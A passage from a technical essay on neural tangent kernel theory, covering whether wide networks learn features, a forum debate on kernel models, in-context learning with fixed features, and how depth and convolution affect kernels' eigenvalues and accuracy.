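Every layer learns in the kernel regime, whereas the random-feature kernel describes training only the last layer. In the tangent kernel of a ReLU network of depth L, every layer contributes equally to the value for two identical inputs. At depth 10, the nine lower layers therefore account for nine tenths of the rate at which an example's error corrects the prediction for that same example. This is consistent with the argument that features are fixed because the lower layers' learning changes the output without giving the upper layers new features to use.

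### How far the activations move

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) derives the size of the movement from one step of gradient descent. In a network of width n, the gradient reaches a hidden neuron through its output weight, which together with the scaling factor is of order 1/√n, so the neuron's activity changes by about 1/√n. More steps don't alter this order as long as their number stays fixed while the width grows.

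If each of the n activities changes by about 1/√n, the vector of all activities changes by about √(n × 1/n) = 1 in length, while the vector itself has length about √n. The output still changes by order 1 because each neuron's activity changes in proportion to its own output weight, so the n contributions add up instead of cancelling. At a width of 10,000, activities of about 1 change by about 0.01, and the activity vector, which has length about 100, moves by about 1.

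To decide whether this counts as feature learning, Yang and Hu measure how similar the hidden layer's activities are for two inputs. Their measure, the feature kernel, is the inner product of the two lists of activities, divided by n. Training changes it by at most order 1/√n, so in the limit it stays at its initial value.

Jacot and colleagues measured a related effect on handwritten digits. They chose a target that differed from the network's initial output by a single eigenfunction of the kernel. With a fixed kernel, the output should move to this target along a straight line in the space of functions. The outputs of networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 all deviated from this line, but the wider networks deviated less.

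### Does the last hidden layer learn after all?

St-Arnaud and colleagues object that infinite width doesn't imply static features. They argue that individual neurons may barely change, but the layer as a whole changes by a length of 1. They support this with a proposition that the inner product ⟨h(x), h(x′)⟩ of the last hidden layer's values at two inputs changes during training, and that in the limit of infinite width it changes with probability 1.

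The proposition doesn't divide the inner product by the width, which makes all the difference. In the formula they use for the movement, neuron j changes by c(x)vⱼ/√n, where c(x) depends on the input and the training errors but is the same for every neuron. The change in the inner product then has two kinds of term:

- The product of the two movements is c(x)c(x′) times the average of vⱼ², which is of order 1.
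- The product of one movement with the other input's initial values is c(x) × (1/√n) Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ(x′). The output weights have random signs, so this is also of order 1.

The inner product itself is a sum over n neurons and is of order n. At a width of 10,000, training therefore changes a quantity in the thousands by a few units. This difference in scale is hard to see in the derivation because the initial inner product is written as the covariance of a single neuron, which is smaller by a factor of n.

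St-Arnaud and colleagues are right that the layer moves, so its activations are not literally constant. But the five-step argument only requires the tangent kernel to be constant, and that kernel depends on averages over neurons, in which the movement disappears. Their own proof takes the kernel of the lower layers to be fixed.

A network's activations can change substantially during training without giving it new features to learn with. Suppose a network has one hidden layer and no activation function, and only the hidden weights are trained. The output is linear in those weights, so the tangent features are exactly fixed. Yang and Hu point out that, with a suitable scaling, the hidden values still move by order 1.

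St-Arnaud and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on part of text8, a collection of English text, and measured how much the last hidden layer changed.

| Change in the last hidden layer | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the change | 4.90 | 10.56 |
| Largest change in one neuron | 0.096 | 0.138 |

In the kernel regime, the first row should stay level as the width grows, and the typical change in a single neuron should shrink. Here both rows increase, and the typical change per neuron (the length divided by √n) rises from about 0.049 to 0.061. The networks may have moved more than the theory allows, or training may have gone further at the larger width. Either way, the measurements don't show the limit that the proposition describes. They also don't show whether the movement was useful.

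### Features move under a different scaling

Chizat and colleagues traced the kernel regime to the scaling of the output, and replacing the factor 1/√n with 1/n avoids that regime. With a learning rate n times larger, the new factor gives the mean-field scaling, in which each activity changes by order 1. The third term in the expansion above, which combines the learning of both layers, is then as large as the other two. Huang and Deng illustrate the difference by training a network on the outputs of another network with two hidden neurons. Under the mean-field scaling, the trained network's neurons move far from their starting points and line up with those two neurons, while under the NTK scaling they stay near where they started.

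Yang and Hu proved that there is no intermediate case. They consider fully connected networks of any depth and scale the factor that multiplies each layer's weights, the variance of the initial weights, and the learning rate as powers of n. They exclude scalings under which the activities or outputs grow without bound, and those under which the output never changes. Under each remaining scaling, the last hidden layer's activities change by about n^(−r) for some r ≥ 0.

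- If r = 0, the features move and the feature kernel changes.
- If r > 0, training follows a fixed kernel in the limit.

The NTK scaling has r = ½ and the mean-field scaling has r = 0. Halverson's calculation covers the scalings between them. If the output carries an extra factor of n^(−p), and the learning rate is adjusted to keep the output's speed of change finite, the features move at a rate proportional to n^(p−½). At a width of 10,000, n^(p−½) is 0.01 for p = 0, which is the NTK scaling, 0.1 for p = ¼, and 1 for p = ½. As the width goes to infinity, the features stop moving for p = ¼ as well as for p = 0.

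The proof assumes that the activation is tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU, and that the number of training steps doesn't grow with the width. Some restriction on the activation is necessary, because the linear network above follows a fixed kernel even though its activations move. The theorem also rules out some natural repairs to the theory, such as keeping the second-order terms of the Taylor expansion to obtain a kernel that changes a little, because no scaling in this family has such a limit.

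The usual way of setting up a network puts it in the kernel regime. With the default initialisation in PyTorch, a widely used software library, a fixed learning rate makes the network's outputs grow without bound as the width n increases. Keeping them finite requires a learning rate proportional to 1/n, which gives r = ½. Yang and Hu propose the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which lets every layer change as much as it can without instability. With one hidden layer, μP is the same as the mean-field scaling. When they trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on photographs from CIFAR-10, the largest usable learning rate fell in proportion to 1/n under the default scaling but stayed constant under μP.

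These results all concern infinite-width limits. A real network has finite width, so its features can move under any of these scalings. The theorem describes how that movement changes as the network gets wider.

### Word embeddings and transfer

Yang and Hu tested the consequences on Word2Vec, a method that assigns a vector to each word so that similar words have similar vectors. The task was to complete analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "queen" as "man" relates to "woman". Infinitely wide networks with moving features did better than both the NTK and finite networks, though the finite networks approached their accuracy as width increased. St-Arnaud and colleagues note that the NTK's accuracy was very close to zero. In a plot of the vectors for large US cities and states, the NTK's vectors were scattered essentially at random. With moving features, cities and states formed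 separate groups, more clearly at infinite width than at width 64.

The kernel fails here because each word enters the network as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The vectors for any two different words are at right angles, so "Texas" and "Ohio" are no more alike in the initial hidden layer than "Texas" and "spoon". Training would have to change these similarities, which it can't do in the kernel regime.

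St-Arnaud and colleagues reply that the experiment used one hidden layer and no activation function, and that a second hidden layer with ReLU makes the activities for different words correlated. It does, but the correlation is the same for every pair of words. The recursion for deep networks gives any two different words a similarity of κ₁(0) ≈ 0.318 after one hidden layer and about 0.49 after two. A deeper network therefore still starts with no information about which words are alike. Their criticism applies only to the experiments, because the theorem covers nonlinear networks of any depth.

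Yang and Hu's experiment shows the value of letting features change during training, but it does not test the effect of depth. They used linear networks with one hidden layer because the time needed to compute the infinite-width limit of nonlinear networks grows exponentially with the number of training steps.

A common form of transfer learning is to train a network on one task, replace its last layer, and train only the new layer on another task. The result on the second task depends on the earlier layers only through the feature kernel. In the kernel regime, training on the first task leaves this kernel unchanged, so it does not help with the second. Yang and Hu proved that this remains true if the second round trains the whole network. Some transfer is possible if the old last layer stays in place. Yang and Hu tested this case on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, with a method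 that trains a network to adapt to new classes from a few labelled examples. The NTK did much worse than the limit in which features change during training.

### A forum debate about simplicity and transfer

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew on this work to argue that kernel models leave out something important. (GP here refers to the random-feature kernel.) According to the post, if neurons can't adapt, a useful "car detector" would have to exist among the random initial neurons, and any complex function is extremely unlikely to appear there by chance.

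The commenter johnswentworth replied that the meaningful features in real networks are often combinations of neurons, and that combinations might change even if single neurons don't. The author answered that almost no combinations change noticeably either, but conceded that some do. An example is the combination that weights each neuron by its influence on the output. The formula in the reply to St-Arnaud and colleagues shows that this concession is small. The last hidden layer moves along its output weights, so the combination that changes is a copy of the lower layers' contribution to the output. The commenter also expected principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activities vary most, to pick out the learned changes. For a fixed set of inputs it probably won't, because the initial activities contribute variation of order n and the learned changes only of order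 1.

The author also revised the claim that transfer is impossible, calling what remains "the minimal amount of transfer learning possible". If the network keeps its last layer, the function g that it learned on the first task replaces the initial output in the kernel regression for the second, and nothing else changes. This helps if the new answers resemble the old ones, but not if the two tasks merely involve the same objects. In the author's example, two tasks both depend on eyes, and the first helps with the second only if the eyes affect the answer in the same way in both. If the new answers are the old ones with the sign reversed, starting from g does harm. At an input with almost no similarity to the new data, the prediction remains g(x) although the right answer is −g(x), so the error is twice what it would have been with a start from zero.

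Another commenter raised a more general objection. A fixed kernel may still favour simple functions, because simple functions may be the ones that random weights produce most often. The preference would then come from the initialisation, with no need for learned features. In reply, the author separated two claims:

- Every function that a large share of random weight settings produce is simple.
- A large share of random weight settings produce every simple function.

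A general preference for simplicity requires both claims, but the known proofs establish only the first, which could hold even for a model that can learn only linear functions. The two agreed that a kernel might have a "pseudosimplicity" preference, which favours simple functions but misses some important kinds.

The NTK's bias toward low-frequency waves on a circle is of this kind. A wave of frequency 1,000 takes hardly more words to describe than one of frequency 2, but its squared norm is about 250,000 times as large. The kernel measures simplicity by smoothness, and no amount of data changes that measure.

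The author suspected that real networks are more data-efficient than their kernels, but called this mostly speculation. A comparison of finite networks with their own empirical kernels moved johnswentworth "moderately" towards the author's view. The networks were more accurate by 0.5 percentage points on handwritten digits, 13 on CIFAR and 18 on a subset of the larger image collection ImageNet.

### In-context learning with fixed features

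Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, showed that kernel regression can do in-context learning on a standard test problem, even though its features are fixed. In-context learning is the ability to infer a task from a few examples in the input and apply it to a new case without changing the weights. Many explanations of this ability instead involve circuits that a language model forms during training.

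In the main example, a task is a hidden vector β of five numbers, and the correct answer to a question x is β·x. Each input to the model contains seven questions with slightly noisy answers and an eighth question without one, for a total of 47 numbers. The training data come from only 16 tasks, so the best strategy for those data is to work out which of the 16 applies. That strategy fails on new tasks, where the best strategy is to estimate β from the seven examples by ridge regression, a standard form of linear regression.

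Turnbull and Simon found that the kernel passes through three phases as the number of training inputs grows. It first learns the average of the 16 tasks. It then learns terms that multiply three of the input numbers together and comes close to the ridge-regression strategy, so it does well on new tasks. With still more data, it adds higher-degree terms, which pull its answers towards the nearest of the 16 tasks, and its performance on new tasks gets worse. Their theory matched experiments with up to 50,000 training inputs.

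The cubic terms work because ridge regression is roughly a weighted sum of the example answers,

Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x₈)

in which an example counts for more if its question resembles the new one. Every product in this sum contains one answer and two entries of questions. The generalising strategy is thus a fairly simple polynomial, and the kernel learns it on the way to a more complicated one.

Turnbull and Simon acknowledge that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient. A count of terms suggests why. There are 18,424 cubic products of 47 variables, and the sum above uses 35 of them. A kernel that treats all input directions alike can't concentrate on those 35 in advance, but a network whose features change during training might learn to concentrate on them. In their experiments with transformers, which do learn features, removing the higher-order statistics of the training tasks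 also substantially delayed memorisation, which the kernel theory links to those statistics.

This result weakens a possible criticism of the kernel theory, because a trained network's sophisticated ability doesn't prove that it needed to learn features to acquire it. The ability doesn't require much depth either. The theory covers kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and their inner product, which includes the NTK of a fully connected network at every depth. With one hidden layer and no biases, the ReLU kernel lacks the necessary cubic terms, for the same reason that it can't learn a wave of frequency 3. Adding biases or a second hidden layer supplies them.

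## Does adding layers enlarge what the kernel can learn?

In the kernel regime, depth can help only by changing the kernel's similarities between inputs at initialization, because training doesn't change them. For fully connected ReLU networks, a deeper kernel doesn't make more functions learnable. Bietti and Bach proved that, for inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, the eigenvalues of the NTK fall like k^(−d) with the frequency k at every fixed depth of three or more. A network with one hidden layer has the same decay, except that without biases its eigenvalues are zero at odd frequencies from 3 upwards. Otherwise, the depth L changes only the constant in front of k^(−d), which grows like L².

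Kernels whose eigenvalues decay at the same rate have the same function space. If the eigenvalues of two kernels differ by at most a fixed factor at every frequency, then the squared norms of any function under the two kernels also differ by at most that factor, so one norm is finite exactly when the other is.

### Why the exponent survives composition

A smooth function contains very little of the high-frequency waves, while a function with a kink contains much more. As a function of the cosine u between two inputs, the NTK is smooth except at u = 1, where the inputs coincide, and u = −1, where they are opposite. Bietti and Bach showed that these two points determine the eigenvalue decay. Write e for 1 − u, and suppose that near u = 1 the kernel is a polynomial in e plus a term c₁e^ν, where ν isn't a whole number. Near u = −1, let the corresponding coefficient be c₋₁. Then for large k

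μₖ ≈ (c₁ ± c₋₁) × C × k^(−(d + 2ν − 1))

with a plus sign for even k and a minus sign for odd k. The number C depends only on d and ν. If ν = 1/2, the eigenvalues fall like k^(−d).

For a deep network, ν follows from the same expansions of κ₁ and κ₀ near 1 that led to the infinite-depth limit. For small e, κ₁ leaves the shortfall e almost unchanged, so the similarity is still about 1 − e after any fixed number of layers. Every backward factor κ₀ is then about 1 − 0.45√e. Each new layer multiplies the old kernel by this factor and adds a similarity close to 1, which gives

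K₂ ≈ 2 − 0.45√e

K₃ ≈ (1 − 0.45√e)(2 − 0.45√e) + 1 ≈ 3 − 3 × 0.45√e

K_L ≈ L − ½L(L − 1) × 0.45√e

Each layer adds to the coefficient of √e, which grows like L², but multiplying these expressions can't produce a lower power of e than √e, so the exponent ν stays at 1/2. A similar calculation gives ν = 3/2 for the random-feature kernel. Its eigenvalues fall like k^(−(d+2)) at every depth, so its function space is smaller than the tangent kernel's and doesn't grow with depth either.

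The formula for μₖ also explains the missing odd frequencies. With one hidden layer and no biases, the √e terms at u = 1 and u = −1 have equal coefficients, so they cancel for odd k. A second hidden layer triples the coefficient at u = 1 and halves the one at u = −1. Their sum, which applies to even k, and their difference, which applies to odd k, are then in the ratio 3.5 to 2.5, so both parities have nonzero eigenvalues that decay at the same rate. The second hidden layer therefore restores the missing odd frequencies, but adding biases to the shallow network does too.

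### How much the constant is worth

For the normalised kernel, K_L/L, the constant is proportional to L − 1. Going from depth 3 to depth 10 therefore multiplies the high-frequency eigenvalues by about 4.5. In ten dimensions, doubling the frequency divides the eigenvalues by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, so the factor of 4.5 raises the frequency at which they fall to a given size by only 16 per cent.

As depth increases, the k^(−d) law also sets in at larger k. The approximation above requires the similarity to stay near 1 − e through all the layers, which holds only for angles much smaller than 1/L. At any fixed nonzero angle, the normalised kernel tends to 1/4 as layers are added. A very deep kernel therefore has a tall, narrow peak at zero angle, and the sharpness of this peak affects the constant in the k^(−d) law.

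### Activations for which depth does matter

The result is different for the step activation, which outputs 1 for a positive sum and 0 otherwise. Its random-feature kernel is κ₀ with one hidden layer, κ₀(κ₀(u)) with two, and so on. Each layer takes the square root of the previous layer's shortfall, up to a constant factor, so the shortfall goes from e to multiples of e^(1/2), e^(1/4) and e^(1/8). Bietti and Bach obtain ν = 1/2^(L−1). Each added layer therefore enlarges the function space by slowing the eigenvalue decay, from k^(−d) at depth 2 to k^(−(d−½)) at depth 3, and ever closer to k^(−(d−1)) after that.

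This gain is limited to networks that train only the output layer. A step function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so the gradients with respect to the hidden weights vanish, and the network has no well-defined tangent kernel.

Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025), in *Beyond ReLU*, extended the analysis to activations that are smooth everywhere except at zero. Let s be the order of the lowest derivative that jumps there, which is 1 for ReLU, LeakyReLU and SELU, and 2 for CELU. With biases, the tangent kernel's eigenvalues fall like k^(−(d+2s−2)) at every depth, so the activation's behaviour at zero determines the function space, and adding layers does not change it.

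They also found a case in which depth enlarges the space of the tangent kernel itself. If the activation is a polynomial of degree m and the network has depth L and biases, the space contains exactly the polynomials of degree up to m^(L−1). For a quadratic activation, this limit rises from 2 at depth 2 to 512 at depth 10. But the limit is finite at every depth, so unlike the ReLU kernel with biases, such a kernel can't approximate every continuous function.

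For other infinitely smooth activations, including tanh and the popular GELU and SiLU, the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of k. Holzmüller and Schölpple leave open whether depth changes the function space in these cases, because precise results exist only for one hidden layer. The theorem that deep and shallow kernels have the same function space therefore covers ReLU and similar activations, but not all activations in current use.

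### Data that don't fill a sphere evenly

Real data rarely lie evenly on a sphere. In *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel Functions*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) remove the assumption that data do so, for ReLU networks with biases in the first and last layers. They append a 1 to each input and rescale the result to length 1, which maps all of d-dimensional space onto half of a sphere in d + 1 dimensions. They then prove that the kernel's eigenvalues decay at the same rate even if the kernel is restricted to part of the sphere or the data are spread unevenly over it.

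The i-th largest eigenvalue decays as i^(−(d+1)/d) at every fixed depth. The theorem requires the data to have a probability density that falls off fast enough far from the origin. This excludes data confined to a lower-dimensional surface, which may describe natural images better. Li and colleagues also derive the learning rate of wide networks with early stopping. Its exponent doesn't depend on depth, as Lai and colleagues had found for residual networks.

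### A standard kernel with the same function space

The Laplace kernel, exp(−c‖x − x′‖), is much older than the NTK and involves no layers. On the unit sphere, the distance between two inputs is √(2e), where e = 1 − x·x′. For nearby inputs the kernel is therefore about 1 − c√(2e), which has the same √e term as the NTK.

Geifman, Yadav and colleagues (2020), in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, proved that the Laplace kernel has the same function space on the sphere as the NTK of a network with one hidden layer and biases. For deeper networks, they proved only that the NTK's space is at least as large as the Laplace kernel's. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, proved that the two spaces are equal for deeper networks too, at about the same time as Bietti and Bach and by a different method. They wrote both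 kernels as power series in u and showed that the coefficients of uⁿ shrink at least as fast as n^(−3/2) for the NTK and exactly at that rate for the Laplace kernel. Subtracting the NTK from a large enough multiple of the Laplace kernel therefore leaves only positive coefficients, so the difference is also a kernel. This is equivalent to the Laplace kernel's function space containing the NTK's.

When Geifman and colleagues fitted Laplace kernels to NTKs of different depths, deeper networks required larger values of c. On the sphere, adding layers therefore has roughly the same effect as increasing c. Raising the distance to a power γ below 1 before taking the exponential does more, making the function space larger than that of the ReLU NTK at any depth, as Chen and Xu also proved.

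The two kernels are also similarly accurate. Across 90 small datasets, Geifman and colleagues report an average accuracy of 81.95 per cent for the NTK and 81.74 per cent for a Laplace kernel that handles input length in the same way. A version of this Laplace kernel with an adjustable power γ reached 82.25 per cent.

They also tested the kernels on HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset with 11 million training examples. The score was the area under the ROC curve, where random guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. The NTK scored 82.1 and the Laplace kernel 82.0. In earlier work, a trained shallow neural network had scored 81.6 and a deep one 88.5. Both kernels were therefore close to the shallow network and well below the deep one, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

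### Depth in image classification and at finite width

Bietti and Bach compared kernels of different depths on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. They trained on 50,000 images with kernel ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the norm of the predictor, and averaged the results over five random selections. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

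| Depth L | MNIST, NTK | MNIST, random-feature | Fashion-MNIST, NTK | Fashion-MNIST, random-feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.49 | 98.60 | 90.65 | 90.75 |
| 3 | 98.53 | 98.67 | 90.62 | 90.87 |
| 4 | 98.49 | 98.66 | 90.55 | 90.89 |
| 5 | 98.46 | 98.65 | 90.50 | 90.88 |

On MNIST, the NTK's accuracy at its best and worst depths differs by 0.07 percentage points, or seven of the 10,000 test images. On Fashion-MNIST, its accuracy falls slightly with each layer. Bietti and Bach suggest that the changing constants or numerical errors may be the cause. The random-feature kernel does slightly better than the NTK at every depth, although its function space is smaller. A larger function space is no advantage if the target is smooth enough to lie in the smaller one.

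These tasks are easy, and accuracy is already so high that depth can improve it only a little. But depth didn't make Belfer and colleagues' kernels more accurate on the harder CIFAR-10 photographs either.

Bietti and Bach also tested random features at finite width, using a fairly smooth target function on the sphere in four dimensions. With about √N neurons per layer for N training examples, one random hidden layer predicted better than two, even though the network with two had more weights. A likely reason is that the second layer computes its random features from the first layer's output, which is already an imperfect sample of the infinite-width kernel. They conclude that, in the kernel regime, a deep network of finite width may be worse than a shallow one.

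### A shallow network with the deep network's kernel

Two kernels with the same function space can still give different predictions from the same data. Simon, Anand and DeWeese (2021), in *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved the stronger result that a network with one hidden layer and the right activation can have exactly the same tangent kernel as a deep one.

Their proof uses the Hermite polynomials h₀, h₁, h₂, …, where hₖ has degree k. If z and z′ are standard Gaussian numbers with correlation u, the average of hₖ(z)hₖ(z′) is uᵏ, and the average of hⱼ(z)hₖ(z′) is zero when j and k differ. Take one hidden layer without biases, and write its activation as the sum of bₖhₖ over all k. The output weights contribute Σₖ bₖ²uᵏ to the tangent kernel, and the hidden weights contribute Σₖ k bₖ²uᵏ. Together they give

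K(u) = Σₖ (1 + k) bₖ² uᵏ

On inputs of equal length, the kernel of any fully connected network is a power series Σₖ aₖuᵏ with nonnegative coefficients aₖ. Setting bₖ = √(aₖ/(1 + k)) reproduces this kernel.

For example, a network with two hidden layers and the activation h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2 has the tangent kernel 7u⁴, as does a network with one hidden layer and the activation √(7/5) h₄. The two networks make identical predictions throughout training in the infinite-width limit if they start from zero output.

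The reverse isn't true. Simon and colleagues proved that some kernels are available only to networks with exactly one nonlinear hidden layer, because their power series aren't compositions of simpler ones. By this measure, adding nonlinear layers reduces the choice of kernels.

To test the idea at finite width, they designed an activation that gives a network with one hidden layer a kernel imitating that of a ReLU network with four. The activation is mainly a shifted ReLU, plus a cosine and a linear term. They trained networks of width 4,096 on 800 examples to predict the quality of red wines from 11 measurements. The training and test errors of the shallow network with the new activation closely followed the deep network's throughout training, while an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer took many times longer to reach a low training error. With the same number of weights, the network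 with the new activation also did better on the test data than the deep network.

The match depends on giving all inputs the same length, as the theory requires. When Simon and colleagues normalised the lengths only on average, agreement remained close on the wine data by most measures but was poor by some measures on another dataset.

Depth can still be a useful design choice despite these results. The ReLU network with four hidden layers had a different kernel from the standard shallow one, and it trained faster. But the benefit came from the shape of the kernel, and changing the activation can produce that shape too.

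The activation can matter far more than depth. Simon and colleagues also trained networks to tell whether a string of 11 bits contains an odd number of ones, using half of the 2,048 possible strings. A ReLU network with four hidden layers classified only 29 per cent of the other strings correctly, worse than guessing. A network with one hidden layer and the activation ½ sin(6z) classified all of them correctly. Kernel theory only partly explains this success, because multiplying the activation by 20 reduced the accuracy to 82 per cent even though it leaves the shape of the kernel unchanged.

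### Which functions become cheaper with depth

The eigenvalue decay describes what happens as the frequency tends to infinity, but we can observe only the largest eigenvalues on a real dataset. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019) gives the example of inputs with 576 coordinates, such as the pixels of a small image, for which there are about 5 × 10¹¹ independent functions of degree 5. Even ImageNet had only about 15 million images, far too few to learn these functions. The differences between kernels that matter in practice may therefore lie in the low degrees, which the k^(−d) law does not describe.

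Yang and Salman study inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. For these inputs, the kernel's eigenfunctions are products of k different coordinates, such as x₁x₄x₇ for k = 3, and all products of the same degree k have the same eigenvalue. They compute each degree's share of the sum of all the eigenvalues, reasoning that a larger share makes functions of that degree easier to learn. They show that in high dimensions the eigenvalues are nearly the same if the inputs instead lie on a sphere or come from a Gaussian distribution.

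Their limit for high dimensions implies that the share of degree k is the coefficient of uᵏ in the kernel's power series, divided by the kernel's value at u = 1. The recursion for deep ReLU networks without biases then gives these shares, in per cent:

| Depth L | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 | Degree 5 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 24 | 0 | 3.3 | 7 |
| 3 | 32 | 21 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 15 |
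| 4 | 23 | 17 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 22 |

The remainder in each row belongs to constant functions. Adding layers moves weight from linear and quadratic functions to more complicated ones. The share of any nonzero degree can't keep growing, because it falls to zero at infinite depth. Each of these degrees therefore has a best depth, beyond which more layers make its functions harder to learn.

Yang and Salman calculated these shares for 128-dimensional inputs and up to 128 hidden layers, and found that the best depth rises with the degree. When they trained finite ReLU networks on polynomials of different degrees, the depth with the lowest validation error also rose with the degree, although for the highest degrees the error was large at every depth. An intermediate depth was also best on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. Yang and Salman describe their measure as a rough indicator, because the relationship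 between a degree's share and the error varied with the degree and with which layers they trained.

Depth can therefore improve a kernel's predictions at a given sample size without enlarging its function space. But the improvement is the same for all functions of the same degree. A deeper fully connected kernel can favour cubic functions in general, but not specifically those that combine three neighbouring pixels.

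## Are there kernels that depth does improve?

Depth does improve some tangent kernels. The finding that deep and shallow kernels have the same function space applies to fully connected networks, which treat an image as a list of numbers in no particular order. Convolutional networks use each pixel's position, and their kernels can become more accurate on photographs as layers are added, up to a certain depth. Even in fully connected networks, depth can speed up training or help a kernel separate two classes, though usually with a drawback.

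### A kernel built from patches

A convolutional layer computes weighted sums over small patches of an image, such as 3 × 3 pixels, and uses the same weights, called a filter, at every position. Each filter produces a new image, called a channel. The number of channels is the width n.

Arora and colleagues worked out how to compute the exact tangent kernel of such a network. In a fully connected network, the forward pass follows a single similarity between two inputs. Here it follows a table S(p, p′), which compares position p in the first image with position p′ in the second. The table starts with products of pixel values, added up over the patch around each position. Each layer then does two things:

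- it applies κ₁ to every entry, after adjusting for length, as a fully connected layer would
- it replaces each entry by the average of S(p + a, p′ + a) over all shifts a that fit inside the filter.

The backward pass does the same with κ₀. Each layer's averaging widens the region that an entry depends on. With 3 × 3 filters, an entry depends on a patch of 5 × 5 pixels after two layers and 21 × 21 after ten.

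The last step depends on how the network produces its output. With flattening, the output layer has separate weights for every position, and the kernel sums only the entries with p = p′. The other entries never affect this sum, because both positions always shift together. The kernel therefore compares each patch only with the patch in the same place in the other image, and a network with a different filter at every position would have the same kernel. (Weight sharing made no difference in recurrent kernels for a similar reason.) With global average pooling, the network averages each channel over the whole image before the output layer, and the kernel sums over all pairs of positions, so a wheel on the left of one photograph counts as similar to a wheel on the right of another. This takes a lot of computation, because two images of 32 × 32 pixels have about a million pairs of positions.

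### Accuracy by depth

Arora and colleagues tested both designs on CIFAR-10, without batch normalisation (rescaling activities during training) or artificially varied training images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with depth counted in layers of weights.

| Depth L | Kernel, flattening | Trained network, flattening | Kernel, pooling | Trained network, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 63.8 |
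| 4 | 65.5 | 60.2 | 75.9 | 80.9 |
| 6 | 66.0 | 64.1 | 76.7 | 83.8 |
| 11 | 65.9 | 69.5 | 77.4 | 82.9 |
| 21 | 64.1 | 75.6 | 77.1 | 83.3 |

The pooling kernel gains seven points between depths 3 and 11, far more than any fully connected kernel gained from depth on these photographs. Most of the improvement comes from adding the fourth layer. With flattening, the kernel gains 1.5 points and then loses them, while the trained network gains almost 16 points and is still improving at depth 21. At depth 3 both kernels beat their trained networks, so the kernels' weakness is that they gain less from additional layers.

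The pooling kernel's gain from depth depends heavily on the architecture. Pooling alone adds 6 points at depth 3 and 13 at depth 21. Extra layers also enlarge the patches, which a shallow network could do with larger filters. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of larger patches from the benefit of combining small patches in stages.

### Functions of nearby pixels become cheap

The eigenvalues help explain why convolution and depth work well together. How fast they fall as a function varies more rapidly depends on the total number of inputs in a fully connected kernel, but on how many pixels the function varies with in a convolutional one. Barzilai, Geifman and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel Perspective of Skip Connections in Convolutional Networks*, calculated eigenvalues for the random-feature kernel of a small network with three layers and four pixels. The eigenvalues fell with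 the frequency k roughly as k^(−5.25) for functions that oscillate in only one pixel, and as k^(−9.8) for functions that oscillate in all four. Doubling the frequency therefore divides the eigenvalue by about 38 in the first case and by about 890 in the second.

Each layer widens the patch of pixels that can affect the output, and a patch that is too small leaves out pixels the target depends on. Adding layers also gives more weight to the middle of the patch, because more paths lead from there to the output. In a row of pixels with filters three pixels wide, three layers create 27 paths, of which seven start at the central pixel and one starts at each end. Barzilai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the eigenvalues at high frequencies that increases with the number of paths.

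Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, showed that infinitely wide convolutional networks can escape the curse of dimensionality, the explosive growth in the number of examples needed as inputs get larger, if the target depends only on small neighbourhoods. They can do this because they adapt to the target's spatial scale. This is probably the best theoretical argument for depth in the kernel regime. The designer has to know that nearby pixels belong together, but doesn't have to know the right patch size beforehand, because a deep convolutional kernel contains patches of many sizes.

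Skip connections strengthen the preference for nearby pixels. Barzilai and colleagues obtained the same bounds on eigenvalue decay with and without them, except for the constants. In the residual kernel, the constant is a weighted sum of the constants for plain convolutional kernels of every depth from 1 to L, as if the network were a mixture of shallow and deep ones. The shallow ones respond only to small patches, so they add weight to the centre. This argument isn't conclusive because it uses lower bounds on the eigenvalues, but they also saw a stronger focus on the centre in both kernels and trained networks with eight layers.

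They also found that a small branch scale does more harm here than in fully connected networks. With γ above 0.5, the infinitely deep kernel is again linear if the output layer is trained. If the output layer is frozen, the kernel becomes that of a two-layer convolutional network, which can represent very few functions. They therefore recommend the usual α = 1.

### When more layers start to hurt

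Depth improves these kernels only up to a point. Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, applied convolutional kernels with flattening to 500 photographs of planes and trucks. Test error fell as depth increased, then rose beyond a certain depth. They saw the same U-shaped curve in residual networks of 10 to 100 layers, trained until they fitted 25,000 CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly. Beyond 34 layers, however, they added all the new blocks to the third of the network's four stages. In a separate test, adding blocks there gave worse results than adding them to the first stage, so the position of the blocks may account for part of the rise.

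Nichani and colleagues explain the curve with a network that has no activation function, whose kernel is

K(x, x′) = Σᵢⱼ Θᵢⱼ xᵢ x′ⱼ

With pooling and no convolutional layers, all the Θᵢⱼ are equal, so the kernel depends only on the average brightness of each of the two images. Each convolutional layer with filters three pixels wide replaces Θᵢⱼ with the sum of Θᵢ₋₁,ⱼ₋₁, Θᵢⱼ and Θᵢ₊₁,ⱼ₊₁, up to a constant factor, where terms beyond the image's edge count as zero.

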